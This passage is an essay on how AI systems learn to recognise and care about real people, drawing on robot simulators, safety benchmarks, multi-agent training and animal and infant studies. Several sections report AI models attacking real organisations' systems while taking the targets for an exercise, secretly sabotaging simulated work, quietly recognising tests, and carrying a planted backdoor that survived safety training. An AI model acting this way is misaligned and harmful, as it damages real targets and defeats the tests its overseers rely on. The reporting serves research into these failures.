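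Blackmailing a fictional character hurts nobody, so an AI that cared only about real people might be willing to do it. The safety of real people would then depend on how well the AI could tell who is fictional.

That judgement failed during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed this largely to the models' false belief that the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic later concluded that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from what they said they believed.

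The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed the moment before it committed to the attack, adding signs that the target was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed near 45%. Telling the model outright that the target was live on the public internet stopped the original plan, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

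The model seems to have had the information it needed and interpreted it in whatever way let it continue the task. A better detector of real people would not correct that. The evidence about concern for people is indirect, since the targets were computer systems and no individual was visible. In a simulated replication, newer models took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

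Other work also indicates that models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, though they rarely say so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models and found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated test prompts from real users' conversations. It scored above 70% at the best layer, on the same scale as the deepfake detectors. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of recognising a test. The test prompts came from standard benchmarks, so the direction may partly reflect the prompts' style.

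Models often fail to recognise realistic scenarios as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 was occasionally unsure whether it was in a safety test but rarely certain. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave 12 models a simulated job at an AI laboratory. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to show whether suspicion made a difference. Research summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of being tested has effects on its behaviour that vary in size and direction between models.

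### Checks that do not depend on appearance

Neither a figure's appearance nor a model's guess can settle whether a real person is there, so a system could ask for other evidence, such as signed provenance, a tamper-evident record of where a file came from. Under the C2PA standard, a camera can sign each picture with a secret key, and anyone can check whether the file has changed since it was signed. The signature shows which device or program signed the file, but not whether the person pictured exists or who they are. A camera can also sign a photograph of a mannequin or of a face on a screen. Many genuine pictures have no signature, because the camera never added one or a website removed it.

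Watermarks label generated images rather than genuine ones. Google's SynthID hides a signal in the pixels of images that Google's models produce. Salamon and colleagues disrupted this signal by passing images lightly through another generator, so a missing watermark proves little. An image with a watermark may still show a real person, because someone may have used an AI tool to brighten a genuine photograph of an injured person. Like signed provenance, a watermark can't establish whether the person in an image is real.

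An identity check can establish who someone is, and therefore that the person exists, because it relies on a record an authority made earlier. A passport's chip, for example, carries the issuing state's digital signature. But the chip alone shows only that its holder existed when the state issued the passport. To connect the passport to the caller, most remote checks compare a live face with the stored photograph, and the face on camera could be generated. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document.

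Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2024 called a personhood credential. An issuer would give each person only one, and the holder could use it to prove that they are a person without revealing who they are. The credential would not show that the holder is the person on the screen, since the holder could lend or sell it to someone running a bot.

A live exchange tests whether a figure responds to something unpredictable, such as a request to turn its head or a question about what the caller has just said. This test works well against recordings. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting with deepfakes of colleagues. According to the police, the fraudsters had prepared the deepfakes in advance, and these barely interacted with the employee. A few questions might therefore have exposed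 the fraud.

A chatbot with a generated face can now answer questions, so a live exchange alone shows that something is responding, but not that it is a person, let alone which one. The evidence is much stronger if the figure has to know a secret agreed in person, or if the system calls back on a number it already had. But these checks identify only whoever has the secret or the phone, who may be someone else.

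These checks are better at confirming that someone is there than at ruling it out. A person lying unconscious after a crash can't answer a question, unlock a phone or hold up a passport. An AI that took a failed check as proof that nobody was there would abandon some of the people who most needed its help.

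## Robots and agents that practise on avatars

Unlike a recording, a simulated person can react to what an AI system does. A robot in a simulator can move closer to a figure, see how it responds, and try again thousands of times without endangering anybody. Developers of robots and self-driving cars rely heavily on this kind of practice. If the problem with learning from images is that the system only watches, interacting with simulated people might solve it, but those people are still animations.

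### How a robot learns to follow an avatar

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator from Meta that puts a virtual version of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, in a furnished home with a humanoid avatar. In one exercise, the robot has to find the avatar and follow it at a safe distance.

1. The simulator picks random points in the home, and a path planner works out the shortest route between them.
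2. The avatar turns stiffly to face the next point, then repeats one recorded walking cycle until it gets there.
3. The robot receives a depth image from a camera on its arm, a yes-or-no signal for whether a humanoid is in view, and the avatar's distance and direction at all times.
4. The robot chooses how to move, and the simulator checks whether the two bodies have touched.
5. The episode ends if they collide or time runs out.

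The researchers measured whether the robot came within one to two metres of the avatar while facing it, how direct its route was, how long it then kept that distance, and how often it collided. These measures depend only on positions and directions. Without a map, a robot trained by reinforcement learning found the avatar in 97% of episodes. It also learned to back away and to make room in narrow spaces, but 51% of its episodes ended in a collision, about the same as for a hand-written program that had a map. The avatar's route doesn't depend on what the robot does, so the exercise isn't a contingent interaction.

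In a second exercise, a robot and an avatar tidy a house together by putting two objects where they belong. A robot that had trained with a single simulated partner succeeded in 98.5% of episodes with that partner, but in only 51% with a mixed group of partners, most of them unfamiliar. Robots that had trained with three or four different partners succeeded in about 72% of episodes with the same group.

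Puig and colleagues then asked 30 people to steer the avatar with a keyboard and mouse. Every episode succeeded, and people finished faster than they did alone. Efficiency was 134% with the robot trained with only one partner and 123% with a robot that had more varied training. The two robots had ranked in the same order in tests with simulated partners, which the researchers take as a sign that automated tests can predict results with people. This is weak evidence, because there were only two robots to rank and the difference between their completion times was not statistically significant.

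The robot with one training partner had a perfect success rate with people, although it had failed about half the time with the mixed group and had not improved since. The people made up the difference by guessing what the robot was trying to do and getting out of its way. A robot can therefore look considerate in a test because the human is accommodating it. This robot still bumped into the avatar in 12% of those episodes.

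### Consequences that nobody bears

In these exercises, a wrong turn wastes the robot's time, and in the first exercise a collision ends the episode, but no person bears these consequences. Even with a volunteer at the keyboard, the robot collided only with an animated figure.

Such practice can still teach a robot how far to stay from a moving body, when to slow down and when to back out of a doorway. These skills should carry over reasonably well, because real people also take up space and walk at a limited speed. But an agent gets the same reward whatever aim leads it to use these skills, even if it is clever enough to know it is in a simulator.

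| What the agent acts for | Score in the simulator | How it would treat a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Anything with a humanoid body | High | Well, if the person is in view |
| People, with avatars as practice | High | Well |
| A high score | High | Depends on what earns a score there |
| People only, so it ignores avatars | Low | Well |

Training would favour the first three agents equally and select against the last, even though it correctly identifies who is a person. In the street example, the picture labels likewise selected against a machine that stopped for someone it couldn't see.

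Medical students practise on manikins and go on to care for patients, so agents that practise on avatars might likewise come to care for people. An agent built on a language model would at least know what a rehearsal is. But medical students usually want to help patients before they start practising, while an agent that got its first concern for anybody from avatars would not already care about people. Practice could also make an agent too ready to believe that it is in a simulator, as Anthropic's models did when they attacked real organisations' systems.

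Simulators have an advantage over photographs. The program records where every avatar is, even one behind a van, so designers can score an agent on what happened to the avatar rather than how the scene looked. They could fill a street with mannequins and hidden avatars as often as they like, and score only what happens to the avatars, without endangering a child. Habitat's first exercise doesn't use this advantage, because the robot receives a signal when a humanoid is in view. An agent trained on scenes with mannequins and hidden avatars might learn to look for a better cue than shape, such as a body that moves by itself.

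But a simulator returns only the consequences that somebody built into it. Habitat registers contact. Its makers could add falls, bruises and complaints, but these would reflect the makers' own ideas of how people get hurt. A real person can react in ways no designer expected, such as by staying out of the kitchen for a week because the robot startled her. Training with avatars can't correct an agent's mistake if its designers built the same mistake into the avatars.

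### Worlds made of predicted pictures

Newer systems generate the training world instead of building it. Google DeepMind announced one such system, Genie 3, in August 2025. Genie 3 starts from a written description and predicts each new frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action, fast enough for a person or an agent to move around in the generated world. The company said these worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes and the system's visual memory reached back about one minute. It listed simulating interactions among several independent agents as an unsolved problem.

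This makes worlds much easier to produce, but it gives up the advantage just described. In Habitat, an avatar behind a wall still has a position, whereas in a generated world the only record of the figure is the model's memory of earlier frames. Someone who stays out of sight too long may not be there when the agent looks again. An agent could learn from this that people it can't see don't matter. Nobody appears to have tested whether agents do learn that, and longer memories would reduce the risk.

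Practising in generated worlds also changes how an agent is scored. SIMA 2, an agent that Google DeepMind introduced in November 2025, follows instructions in video games and has also practised in worlds made by Genie 3. It first learns from recordings of people playing. It can then improve by itself, while a Gemini model suggests tasks and estimates how well it did them. In a generated world, that estimate has to be based on the frames alone, and the figures in them have no condition that could change.

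In February 2026 Waymo described a driving simulator, based on Genie 3, that generates matching camera and lidar data for events too rare or dangerous to wait for. One example was a pedestrian in a Tyrannosaurus costume. A detector that relied on human shape might miss that person. Waymo's software has driven billions of simulated miles, and the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries suggests that practice on rendered pedestrians can help protect real ones. The record doesn't show how much simulation contributed, because the cars have also driven a great many miles on real streets.

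The evidence from robots that work close to people is less encouraging. *LEASH* (2026) tested robots controlled by general-purpose AI models on 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. The robots worked smoothly in simulated scenes, but in similar scenes with real people they struggled to balance doing the task with working with the person. *LEASH* calls this difference the "Human-Presence Gap".

Poor timing may be one cause. In many of these systems, an AI model issues a command and checks the scene again only when the command has finished. *Tripwire* (2026) describes a method that monitors the person while each command runs. The method raised the share of completed tasks from 20.8% to 38.7% with one robot controller, and it reduced contact with the person with every controller tested. Its safety score is the share of episodes without contact, so a harmless brush of the sleeve counts the same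 as a broken wrist. This suits an engineer who wants no contact at all, but a high score is little evidence of whether the robot acts for the person's good.

### What the ASIMOV benchmark measures

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark is a more direct attempt to test whether AI models understand how people get hurt. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices from cameras on robots and on people's heads. One model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator drew it in. The first model then wrote instructions for the new picture, including one that tells a recycling robot to ignore a curious child and crush the rubbish.

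The model under test classifies each instruction as undesirable or not, and its score is how often its answers match those of human judges. The best score, 84.3%, came from a model that was also given a "constitution", a list of rules that the researchers had generated from similar examples.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which starts from reports of real injuries from the emergency departments of about 100 US hospitals. One report concerns a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. An AI model turned such reports into 319 short written scenarios, and a video generator produced 287 clips of five to ten seconds. Five people answered the questions about each one, and the researchers discarded cases on which the five disagreed too much. A separate set of 164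 generated images tests whether a model stays within a robot's physical limits, such as the heaviest object it can lift.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 92.3%, average of three top models |
| Judge whether the danger is severe | 88.7%, average of the same models |
| Judge how an action would affect the danger | 74%, top models |
| Judge how severe the danger is after the action | 66%, top models |
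| Find the last moment to intervene in a video, to within half a second | 56% of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point to suitable objects without breaking the robot's limits | Limits broken in 38.6% of cases, best model |

The three top models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have since overtaken them, and the pattern in the results matters more than the scores. The models were good at naming a danger in a text but clearly worse at judging how an action would affect it. Their accuracy at recognising dangers also fell in video, by 27% for Claude and 40% for GPT-5.

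These tests measure judgement about descriptions and images of harm. By the time a model considers the pill, the hospital's note about the boy has been rewritten as a scenario and perhaps turned into a generated clip, and a correct answer makes no child safer. The hospital reports are still a valuable starting point because they describe dangers that have actually injured people, including many that no designer of a simulator would have imagined. Jindal and colleagues also point out that the alternative, waiting for robots to cause accidents, would yield little data and do people great harm.

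Google DeepMind also uses such questions for training. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the company trained its robot-reasoning models further on ASIMOV examples and scored them on how well they agreed with human assessments of safety. As with language models that reject molecular smileys, a good score shows that a model can identify what people consider harmful, which it could do without caring. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object more narrowly that yes-or-no safety questions don't adequately show whether a model makes safe decisions. Their own test includes 540 tasks that unfold over a longer period.

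The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing how a model behaves. Google DeepMind released it in July 2026 with a new family of robot models. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it tests whether a model controlling a robot refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a human for help when unsure. On a separate benchmark for detecting people nearby, the new reasoning model beat its predecessor and other leading models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid robot when someone is close and lets it resume work only when the area is clear.

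The robot's stopping is better evidence about its conduct than any multiple-choice answer. But a robot that stopped for anything shaped like a person would do equally well unless the test included mannequins and people the camera couldn't see. The terms in *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's official description of the model, bar its use in healthcare, transport and other work where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone. Tests on real users are scarce across the field. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that scores whether real robots do what real users want over repeated sessions.

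### Growing care among simulated agents

Emmett Shear thinks that AIs could learn to care in simulations, as long as the other characters are also AIs that are learning. Shear, who founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, now runs Softmax, a small research company he set up with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. Core Memory quotes his view that general principles govern alignment in any group of learners, from an ant colony to a human team.

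In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, a podcast interview from late 2025, Shear argues that a very powerful AI is dangerous if its owners can't control it, and also if they can, because it will carry out their foolish wishes. He wants AIs that care about people and can refuse. He thinks care comes before goals and values, and describes it as the weight a mind gives to the possible states of something. For example, he gives great weight to his son's states. He guesses that care is "basically like a reward", in that a creature cares about a state to the extent that the state correlates with survival or, for an AI, with the training score.

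Softmax puts many agents in simple game-like worlds where they earn points by cooperating and competing with each other. Shear compares this to training language models, which learn from every kind of text before their makers train them for a particular job. His agents would first meet every kind of social situation, including teams that form, break up and change the rules. In the sequence Softmax describes in *Align to flourish*, small groups of agents learn to share goals, then successful groups act as larger agents and train with others like them. The cycle repeats until the agents can enter into the same kind of alignment with humans.

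Agarwal (2026), in *Red Button, Blue Button*, argues for this training using an online poll. Everyone presses a red or a blue button. Those who press red always survive, while those who press blue survive only if most people press blue. AI models that answered quickly often chose blue, and models that reasoned at length more often chose red. Agarwal calls the results inconclusive because small changes in wording alter the answers. He suspects that the quick answers are habits picked up from human text, and that models need to practise with other reasoners before they can cooperate reliably under pressure.

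If Shear is right that care attaches to whatever accompanies reward, agents that earn all their points among other agents should come to care about those agents. Humans take no part in the early rounds, so agents would not be rewarded for attending to them. Simulated teammates would then be the proxy for people, and a more persuasive one than a mannequin because they remember, bargain and retaliate. Agents might also learn to cooperate purely as a strategy for dealing with partners who can return favours or punish them, which someone lying unconscious after a crash cannot do.

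Shear hopes that the agents will generalise, so that AIs care about other beings like themselves and correctly infer that humans are such beings. He would settle at first for something like a dog, which cares about the other dogs and the humans in its pack. Dogs are an awkward example of this generalisation, because breeders selected them for life with people, and puppies that grow up without human contact tend to fear people.

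The hope has some basis, since people sometimes extend their concern to strangers and animals. But agents could draw the boundary of "beings like us" in many places, and nothing in the games favours one that includes humans. Agarwal himself acknowledges that cooperative groups in nature and history have also produced cancers, mass slavery and factory farming. Slaveholders lived among the people they enslaved and talked to them every day, so they could detect these people and still failed to care about them.

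Softmax doesn't appear to have published an experiment on whether agents trained this way treat people any better. Its *Essays and research* lists eight items, including two essays from October 2026 in which Bloomin and Shear discuss trust and survey the field. Its current project, described in *Train, eval, test, repeat*, is a set of multiplayer game leagues that people enter together with their coding agents. Softmax claims that the cooperation and negotiation that agents learn in these leagues carry over into the real world.

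### Whether real people could correct it later

A defender of Softmax could answer that concern for the wrong beings in the early rounds doesn't matter if later training among people redirects it. The leagues already include people, and the plan ends with them. The Habitat results give this reply some support, because general social skills seem to transfer. Robots that had practised with several simulated partners coped better with unfamiliar ones, and both of the robots tested with people made those people faster, although neither robot had trained with a human.

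Those results concern skill at tidying a house, however, and that skill depended heavily on who the training partners were. The robot trained with one partner had learned to work with that partner in particular, and its near-perfect training record did not reveal the problem.

Later training can also leave an earlier habit in place if it never brings the habit out. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and colleagues taught language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove the habit. The researchers planted the habit on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that such habits arise by themselves. But an agent that preferred other agents to people would show it only when it had to choose between them, and games with human teammates might never require that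 choice. Agents in a league advance by winning, so a teammate's interests affect the score only to the extent that serving them helps the team win.

Leagues that mix people and agents would suit the missing experiment. An agent would have two equally useful teammates, one human and one simulated, and could protect the winnings of only one. The prize should be real money, so that a person bears the loss. The researchers would then repeat the game with a human who can't help the agent in return. If an agent first trained among other agents protects the human only when the human can help it in return, further practice with people has taught it little beyond who makes a good trading partner.

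## How frogs, chicks and infants come to track real others

A frog catches flies by flicking out its tongue at small dark things that move past it. It will snap at a lead pellet the same way, and it can starve among dead flies because they don't move. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described fibres in the frog's optic nerve that respond to small moving objects. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether those fibres signal a fly, a piece of food, a dark moving dot or only a pattern of light on the frog's eye.

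We can ask the same question about a machine that protects whatever sets off its person detector. Animals are a useful comparison because they too sense others only through traces such as light, sound and smell. Yet a chick usually ends up following its real mother, and children learn to talk to real people.

### What the frog's signal is about

Any account of what the frog's signal is about must allow the signal to be mistaken. If the signal is about flies, it is false when a pellet triggers it, but if it is about dark moving dots, it is true of the pellet, even though the pellet is bad food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that philosophers pay much attention to this possibility of misrepresentation.

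One approach starts from causes. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, identified a signal's content with the condition at its source that the signal lawfully depends on. His definition is strict. A signal r carries the information that something is F only if

P(F | r, k) = 1 and P(F | k) < 1

where k stands for what the receiver already knows. The signal has to make F certain when it was not certain before. Since a pellet can set off the frog's signal, the signal never carries the information that a fly is there, only that something small and dark is moving. Better senses are valuable on this account, because a frog that could also smell its prey might have a signal that no pellet sets off. But the account seems to rule out mistakes, since anything that can trigger a signal becomes part of what the signal is about.

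Dretske proposed that a learning period fixes what a concept is about. If a teacher makes sure that a child's new concept responds only to robins during the lessons, then the concept is about robins, and applying it to another red bird later is an error. Jerry Fodor objected that the other bird would also have triggered the concept during the lessons if one had flown past. The same objection applies to a pedestrian detector trained on streets that happened to contain no mannequins.

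In later work Dretske gave rewards a role. As the philosopher Stephen Stich explains, an animal may have an inner state C that indicates some condition F. Conditioning links C to a movement M because C indicates F, and from then on C has the function of indicating F. If C occurs without F, it fails to perform that function. On this account, the function C acquires depends on what the reward depended on as well as on what the senses can detect.

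Ruth Millikan goes further in this direction by distinguishing the part of a system that produces a signal from the part that uses it, which she calls the consumer. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, the producer's job is to make signals that help the consumer do its job when, and only when, some state of affairs holds. The signal is about that state of affairs. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with the alarm calls of monkeys. One call sends the monkeys up into the trees, which helps them survive a leopard, so the call is about leopards. Other calls make them look up for an eagle or down for a snake.

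In the frog, the consumer of the signal is whatever controls the tongue. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when they swallowed food, so on Millikan's account the signal is about food, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. Likewise, in the street example, training on picture labels would make a machine's signal about whatever annotators call a person, while training on labels based on what actually happened would make it about people. The account therefore favours training on consequences, and using a better camera wouldn't change that.

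The frog still swallows the pellet, even if we call that a mistake. An animal can learn from consequences during its own life, but the lesson may be imprecise. In experiments published in 1960, Lincoln Brower and colleagues offered live bumblebees to toads. After a few stings, the toads refused both bumblebees and the harmless robber flies that look like them. Although the toads had learned from real stings, they attached the lesson to the bees' appearance.

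Critics doubt that Millikan's account describes the frog correctly. Peter Schulte's *How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes testing such theories by whether they fit the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour, and argues that hers fails. To explain why a frog snaps at a pellet and ignores a dead fly, a biologist needs to mention the object's size and movement, but its food value explains nothing. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that no existing theory can settle whether the frog's signal is about a small moving thing or about food, and offers a new theory. The difficulty resembles the one about traits that spread together in training. Moving dots and food nearly always coincided in the frog's past, so natural selection did little to favour a response to one over the other.

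Causal theories also have trouble explaining why the signal isn't about the image on the frog's retina, which causes it more reliably than any fly does. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, offers a solution based on perceptual constancy, an idea already central to Tyler Burge's theory of perception. A system has constancy if its output stays the same for the same object while the image changes. A person 1.7 metres tall takes up about 19 degrees of the view from 5 metres away and about 10 degrees from 10 metres. A visual system that combines this angle with an estimate of distance can arrive at the same height both times. No single image goes with that output, which is a reason to think the output is about the person's height. Toads have a version of this ability and can select prey by its real size. Justin Garson has criticised Schulte's solution and prefers one closer to Dretske's.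 Schulte (2022) replies to him in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*.

Constancy works better with better senses, especially in a body that can move around. Anyone who walks past a poster can see that the figure's nose never hides its far cheek, as a real nose would. But a mannequin passes every such check because it is solid. Constancy lets a system use an image to perceive an object, but the system needs something else to recognise that the object is a person.

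I don't expect philosophy to settle what that something is, because all three accounts agree about what the frog does. Some philosophers accept that a signal as simple as the frog's has no precise content, and look for precise content in mental states used in reasoning. A person who mistakes a pellet for a raisin can pick it up, feel its weight and change their mind, but the frog has little that could overrule its first response before it snaps.

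### Chicks that follow boxes

A newly hatched chick soon becomes attached to a conspicuous object, usually a moving one, and follows it. Biologists call this imprinting. In a farmyard the object is nearly always the mother hen, but in a laboratory it can be a red box. The chick follows the box even though the box can't lead it to food or protect it from a cat.

Chicks also hatch with preferences. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, tested 40 chicks that had never seen a face, not even another chick's. The chicks hatched in darkness and lived alone until the second day, when the researchers placed each one in the middle of a short runway. A photograph of a woman's face was at one end, and a scrambled version with the same colours and the same mix of coarse and fine detail was at the other. Twenty-nine chicks went to the face first and 11 to the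 scrambled version. Over six minutes, 71% of the time the chicks spent at either end was beside the face.

The researchers showed similar pairs of pictures to 13 human newborns, who spent 78% of their looking time on the face. The newborns were between one and five days old and had already seen real faces, so they, unlike the chicks, could have learned the preference quickly.

This preference is very broad. In earlier experiments that Rosa Salva and colleagues summarise, a hen's head on a box attracted chicks as much as a whole stuffed hen did. So did a stuffed duck and a stuffed polecat, although polecats eat chickens. A leading theory explains this with two mechanisms. CONSPEC, an inborn template of roughly three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background, directs the young animal's attention. CONLERN then learns what particular individuals look like. A crude template is good enough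 in a nest, where nearly everything with a face is the mother or a sibling.

The inborn preference can also correct an early mistake. Chicks that imprinted on a red box and then spent time with a stuffed hen came to prefer the hen, but chicks that started with the stuffed hen did not switch to the box. In another experiment, chicks that had imprinted on a live hen could not later imprint on a rotating cup or a toy windmill.

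These results give some hope that training among people could redirect an AI that first learned to care about simulated agents. But the correction worked in chicks because they already preferred the right kind of object, and following a box had not erased that preference. An AI would have such a preference only if its designers or its earlier training had supplied one. Even then, the AI might not come to care about real people, since the corrected chicks had moved from a poor likeness of a hen to a better one.

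Other animals show similar preferences. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques raised for several months without seeing any faces. The monkeys still preferred faces to other things, and liked human and monkey faces equally. After seeing faces of only one of the two species, they came to prefer that species' faces. *Face detection mechanisms* reports the same inborn preference in tortoises, which get no care from their parents, so the preference probably did not evolve only to help the young find a caregiver.

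None of this amounts to concern for anybody. An inborn template directs an animal's gaze, but the animal's response varies. *Origins of Knowledge* notes that eye-like patterns can also make chickens freeze as if they had met a predator. The theory of human sympathy proposed by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, includes inborn detectors but also requires rewards.

### Learning Mandarin from a person or a television

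Infants offer a more direct comparison between recordings and live people. Very young infants can hear differences between the speech sounds of all languages. Between 6 and 12 months, they become much worse at hearing the differences that their own language doesn't use. *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether some contact with a foreign language could reverse this.

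Nine-month-old American infants attended 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks, in which native Mandarin speakers read them books and played with toys, making frequent eye contact and using each infant's name. A control group had the same kind of sessions in English. The researchers then tested whether the infants could tell two similar Mandarin syllables apart. They repeated one syllable and sometimes switched to the other, and the infants had learned that they would see a mechanical toy if they turned their heads at a switch. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The Mandarin group did about as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

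The researchers also filmed the same speakers with the same books and toys, from the infant's point of view. One new group of infants watched these recordings on a television and another only heard them. Neither group learned anything measurable, though they heard about 50% more syllables than the infants who met the speakers.

This is weaker support for live contact over better recordings than it looks, because a live speaker differs from a televised one in several ways at once. She is physically present, she reacts to the infant, and infants watch her more closely. On a five-point scale, observers rated infants' attention at 3.5 for live Mandarin, 2.8 for video and 1.5 for sound alone. The groups were also small. Only 10 of the 16 infants who began the live Mandarin sessions finished them and took the test, compared with 28 of the 32 who had recordings.

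The recordings must have contained the information that the infants needed, because speech-recognition software learns to tell such sounds apart from recordings alone. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a live person attracts infants' attention and motivates them to learn, and that her gaze shows them what she is talking about. They also suggest that infants may learn speech preferentially from live humans, which would keep them from wasting effort on other sounds, such as birdcalls and slamming doors. If so, the presence of a live person filters what an infant learns. An AI in training has no such filter, and learns from whatever data its developers give it. The experiment is therefore evidence about infants' attention, but only weak evidence that recordings lack what a machine would need.

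Later research has confirmed part of the result and complicated the rest. In an experiment of similar length, infants learned Spanish sounds from live tutors, as measured by their brain activity (Conboy 2015). But *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (UConn Today, 2018) describes a 2018 study in which infants could play Kuhl's Mandarin videos by touching a screen. Those who did so beside another infant showed signs of better learning than those who were alone, even though the speaker in the video was no more responsive to the pairs. The researchers think that a companion makes infants more alert, which helps them learn.

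In *Can Infants Perceive and Learn New Information from Extended Reality?*, Liu, Condie and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters that a teacher is in the room, and whether it matters that she can react to the infant. They taught 144 Australian infants two puppets' names that differed only in Mandarin tone. Some infants met the puppeteer in person. Others saw her projected life-size on a wall, either live from the next room, where she could react to them, or in a recording. Infants paid most attention to the puppeteer in the room and least to the recording (81% and 64% of the time in the older group), but the researchers report that infants aged 18 to 24 months learned equally well from the projections and in person. These infants were much older than Kuhl's, and with only about 24 in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

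### Whether a responsive face on a screen is enough

Video chat separates responsiveness from presence, because the person on the screen can respond but isn't in the room. In *Skype me! Socially Contingent Interactions Help Toddlers Learn Language*, Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2013) taught new verbs to 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months. As *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* explains, some learned from an experimenter in the room, some over video chat, and some from a recording of the experimenter chatting with a different child. The recording was a good control because it had the smiles, pauses and questions of a real exchange, but the experimenter was responding to the other child. Toddlers learned the verbs in person and over video chat, but not from the recording.

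*Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018), a larger experiment, found otherwise. It tested 176 toddlers on the name of an unfamiliar object. The speaker looked into a bucket and named the object hidden inside while another unfamiliar object was in plain view, so the toddlers had to work out what she meant from her gaze. She was either in the room or on a screen, and she either used the child's name and waited for the child's attention or followed a fixed script. The toddlers were then asked four times to pick the right object, so guessing would average two correct picks.

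| How the speaker taught the word | 24 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64 | 3.09 |
| In the room, scripted | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| On a screen, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On a screen, scripted | 2.18 | 2.00 |

Both age groups did reliably better than guessing with a responsive speaker in the room, and the older group also did so with a scripted speaker in the room. No other scores were reliably better than guessing. For the older toddlers, having the speaker in the room made a significant difference, but responsiveness did not. For the younger ones, the differences between the four conditions were not statistically significant, so the results don't show that they needed a responsive speaker. Each score came from 22 toddlers, so the experiment may also have missed a small benefit from responsive video.

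The tasks differed in ways that might explain the disagreement. Roseberry and colleagues tested toddlers with clips on a screen, while Troseth and colleagues asked them to apply what they had seen on a screen to real objects. The toddlers in *Let's Chat* also had no warm-up over video. In an earlier experiment that Troseth and colleagues describe, a woman on a live video link talked for five minutes with each two-year-old and the parent, played a game with the child, and told the child about a sticker in a box under the child's chair. Afterwards, children used her directions to find a hidden object about as well as if she had been in the room. Without such an introduction, children had followed directions from a person in the room about three times as often as from one on a screen. Mentioning the sticker may have mattered because it showed that the woman knew about the child's surroundings.

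On average, studies don't show that children learn more from video when it is responsive. Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning from video*, combined 122 results from 59 reports on children up to age six. Children learned less from video than in person, by about half a standard deviation, and it made no difference whether the video was live or recorded. The gap shrank with age. Strouse and Samson warn that the true gap may be smaller, because journals may have been less likely to publish studies that found none. Physical presence may still matter for reasons other than image size. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which the partner appeared the same size in person and on a live screen, and two- to three-year-olds still learned more words in person.

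Children can also learn from conversations they aren't part of. In *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video*, 64 toddlers watched a speaker name an object. They were more likely to learn the word when she was talking to another adult than when she spoke to them directly, both in person and on video. Children may therefore learn something from a video of two people responding to each other that they wouldn't learn from one of a person talking to the camera. This is mildly encouraging for AI systems that learn from video, since much of it shows people interacting.

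All of these studies measure how well children learn words, but the question here is whether they can tell who is really there. There is better evidence that responsiveness matters for that. In *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* (Gaudreau, King and colleagues, 2020), an adult read a story to 58 four-year-olds in person, over video chat or in a recording that paused for answers. The children learned equally well in all three cases, but they answered the reader's questions more often when she could hear them, so they evidently noticed the difference.

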